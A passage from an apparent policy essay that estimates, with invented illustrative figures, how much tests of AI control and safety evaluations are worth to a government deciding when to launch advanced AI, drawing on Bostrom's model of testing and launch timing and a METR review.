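| Whether control will fail, for certain | $1.34 trillion | $0.94 trillion |

In this example, even a test of control that is wrong one time in five is worth more than a perfect forecast of AI progress, because the two possible answers about control are much further apart than the possible forecasts. The figures depend on the invented 18.2% and 0.2%. A government that already knew the risk at each level of ability would learn nothing from the test.

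Bostrom calculated how much safety tests would improve outcomes in his model. The decision-maker doesn't know whether the initial risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. The tests can pick out terrible systems but can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. Across eight scenarios, they improve the expected outcome by between 0.06% and 3.6%. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait after the system is ready from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, good results let the decision-maker launch two years earlier on average, at a slightly higher risk.

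More accurate tests could be worth much more. Suppose, in Bostrom's basic model, that today's risk is equally likely to be 5% or 95% and falls by 10% a year. Without further information, the best plan is to wait 9.4 years, which gives a life expectancy of about 910 years. Someone who knew the true risk would launch at once if it were 5% and wait 15.5 years if it were 95%, for an average life expectancy of about 1,060 years.

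Measurements cost very little compared with these stakes. METR's review of Anthropic took about half a person-year of work. If a study like that had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing which kind of progress is coming, it would still be worth $300 million to the government in the example. But it would be worth nothing if nobody were prepared to act on the result. Bostrom likewise says his tests improve the outcome only if decision-makers are willing and able to let the results change the launch date.
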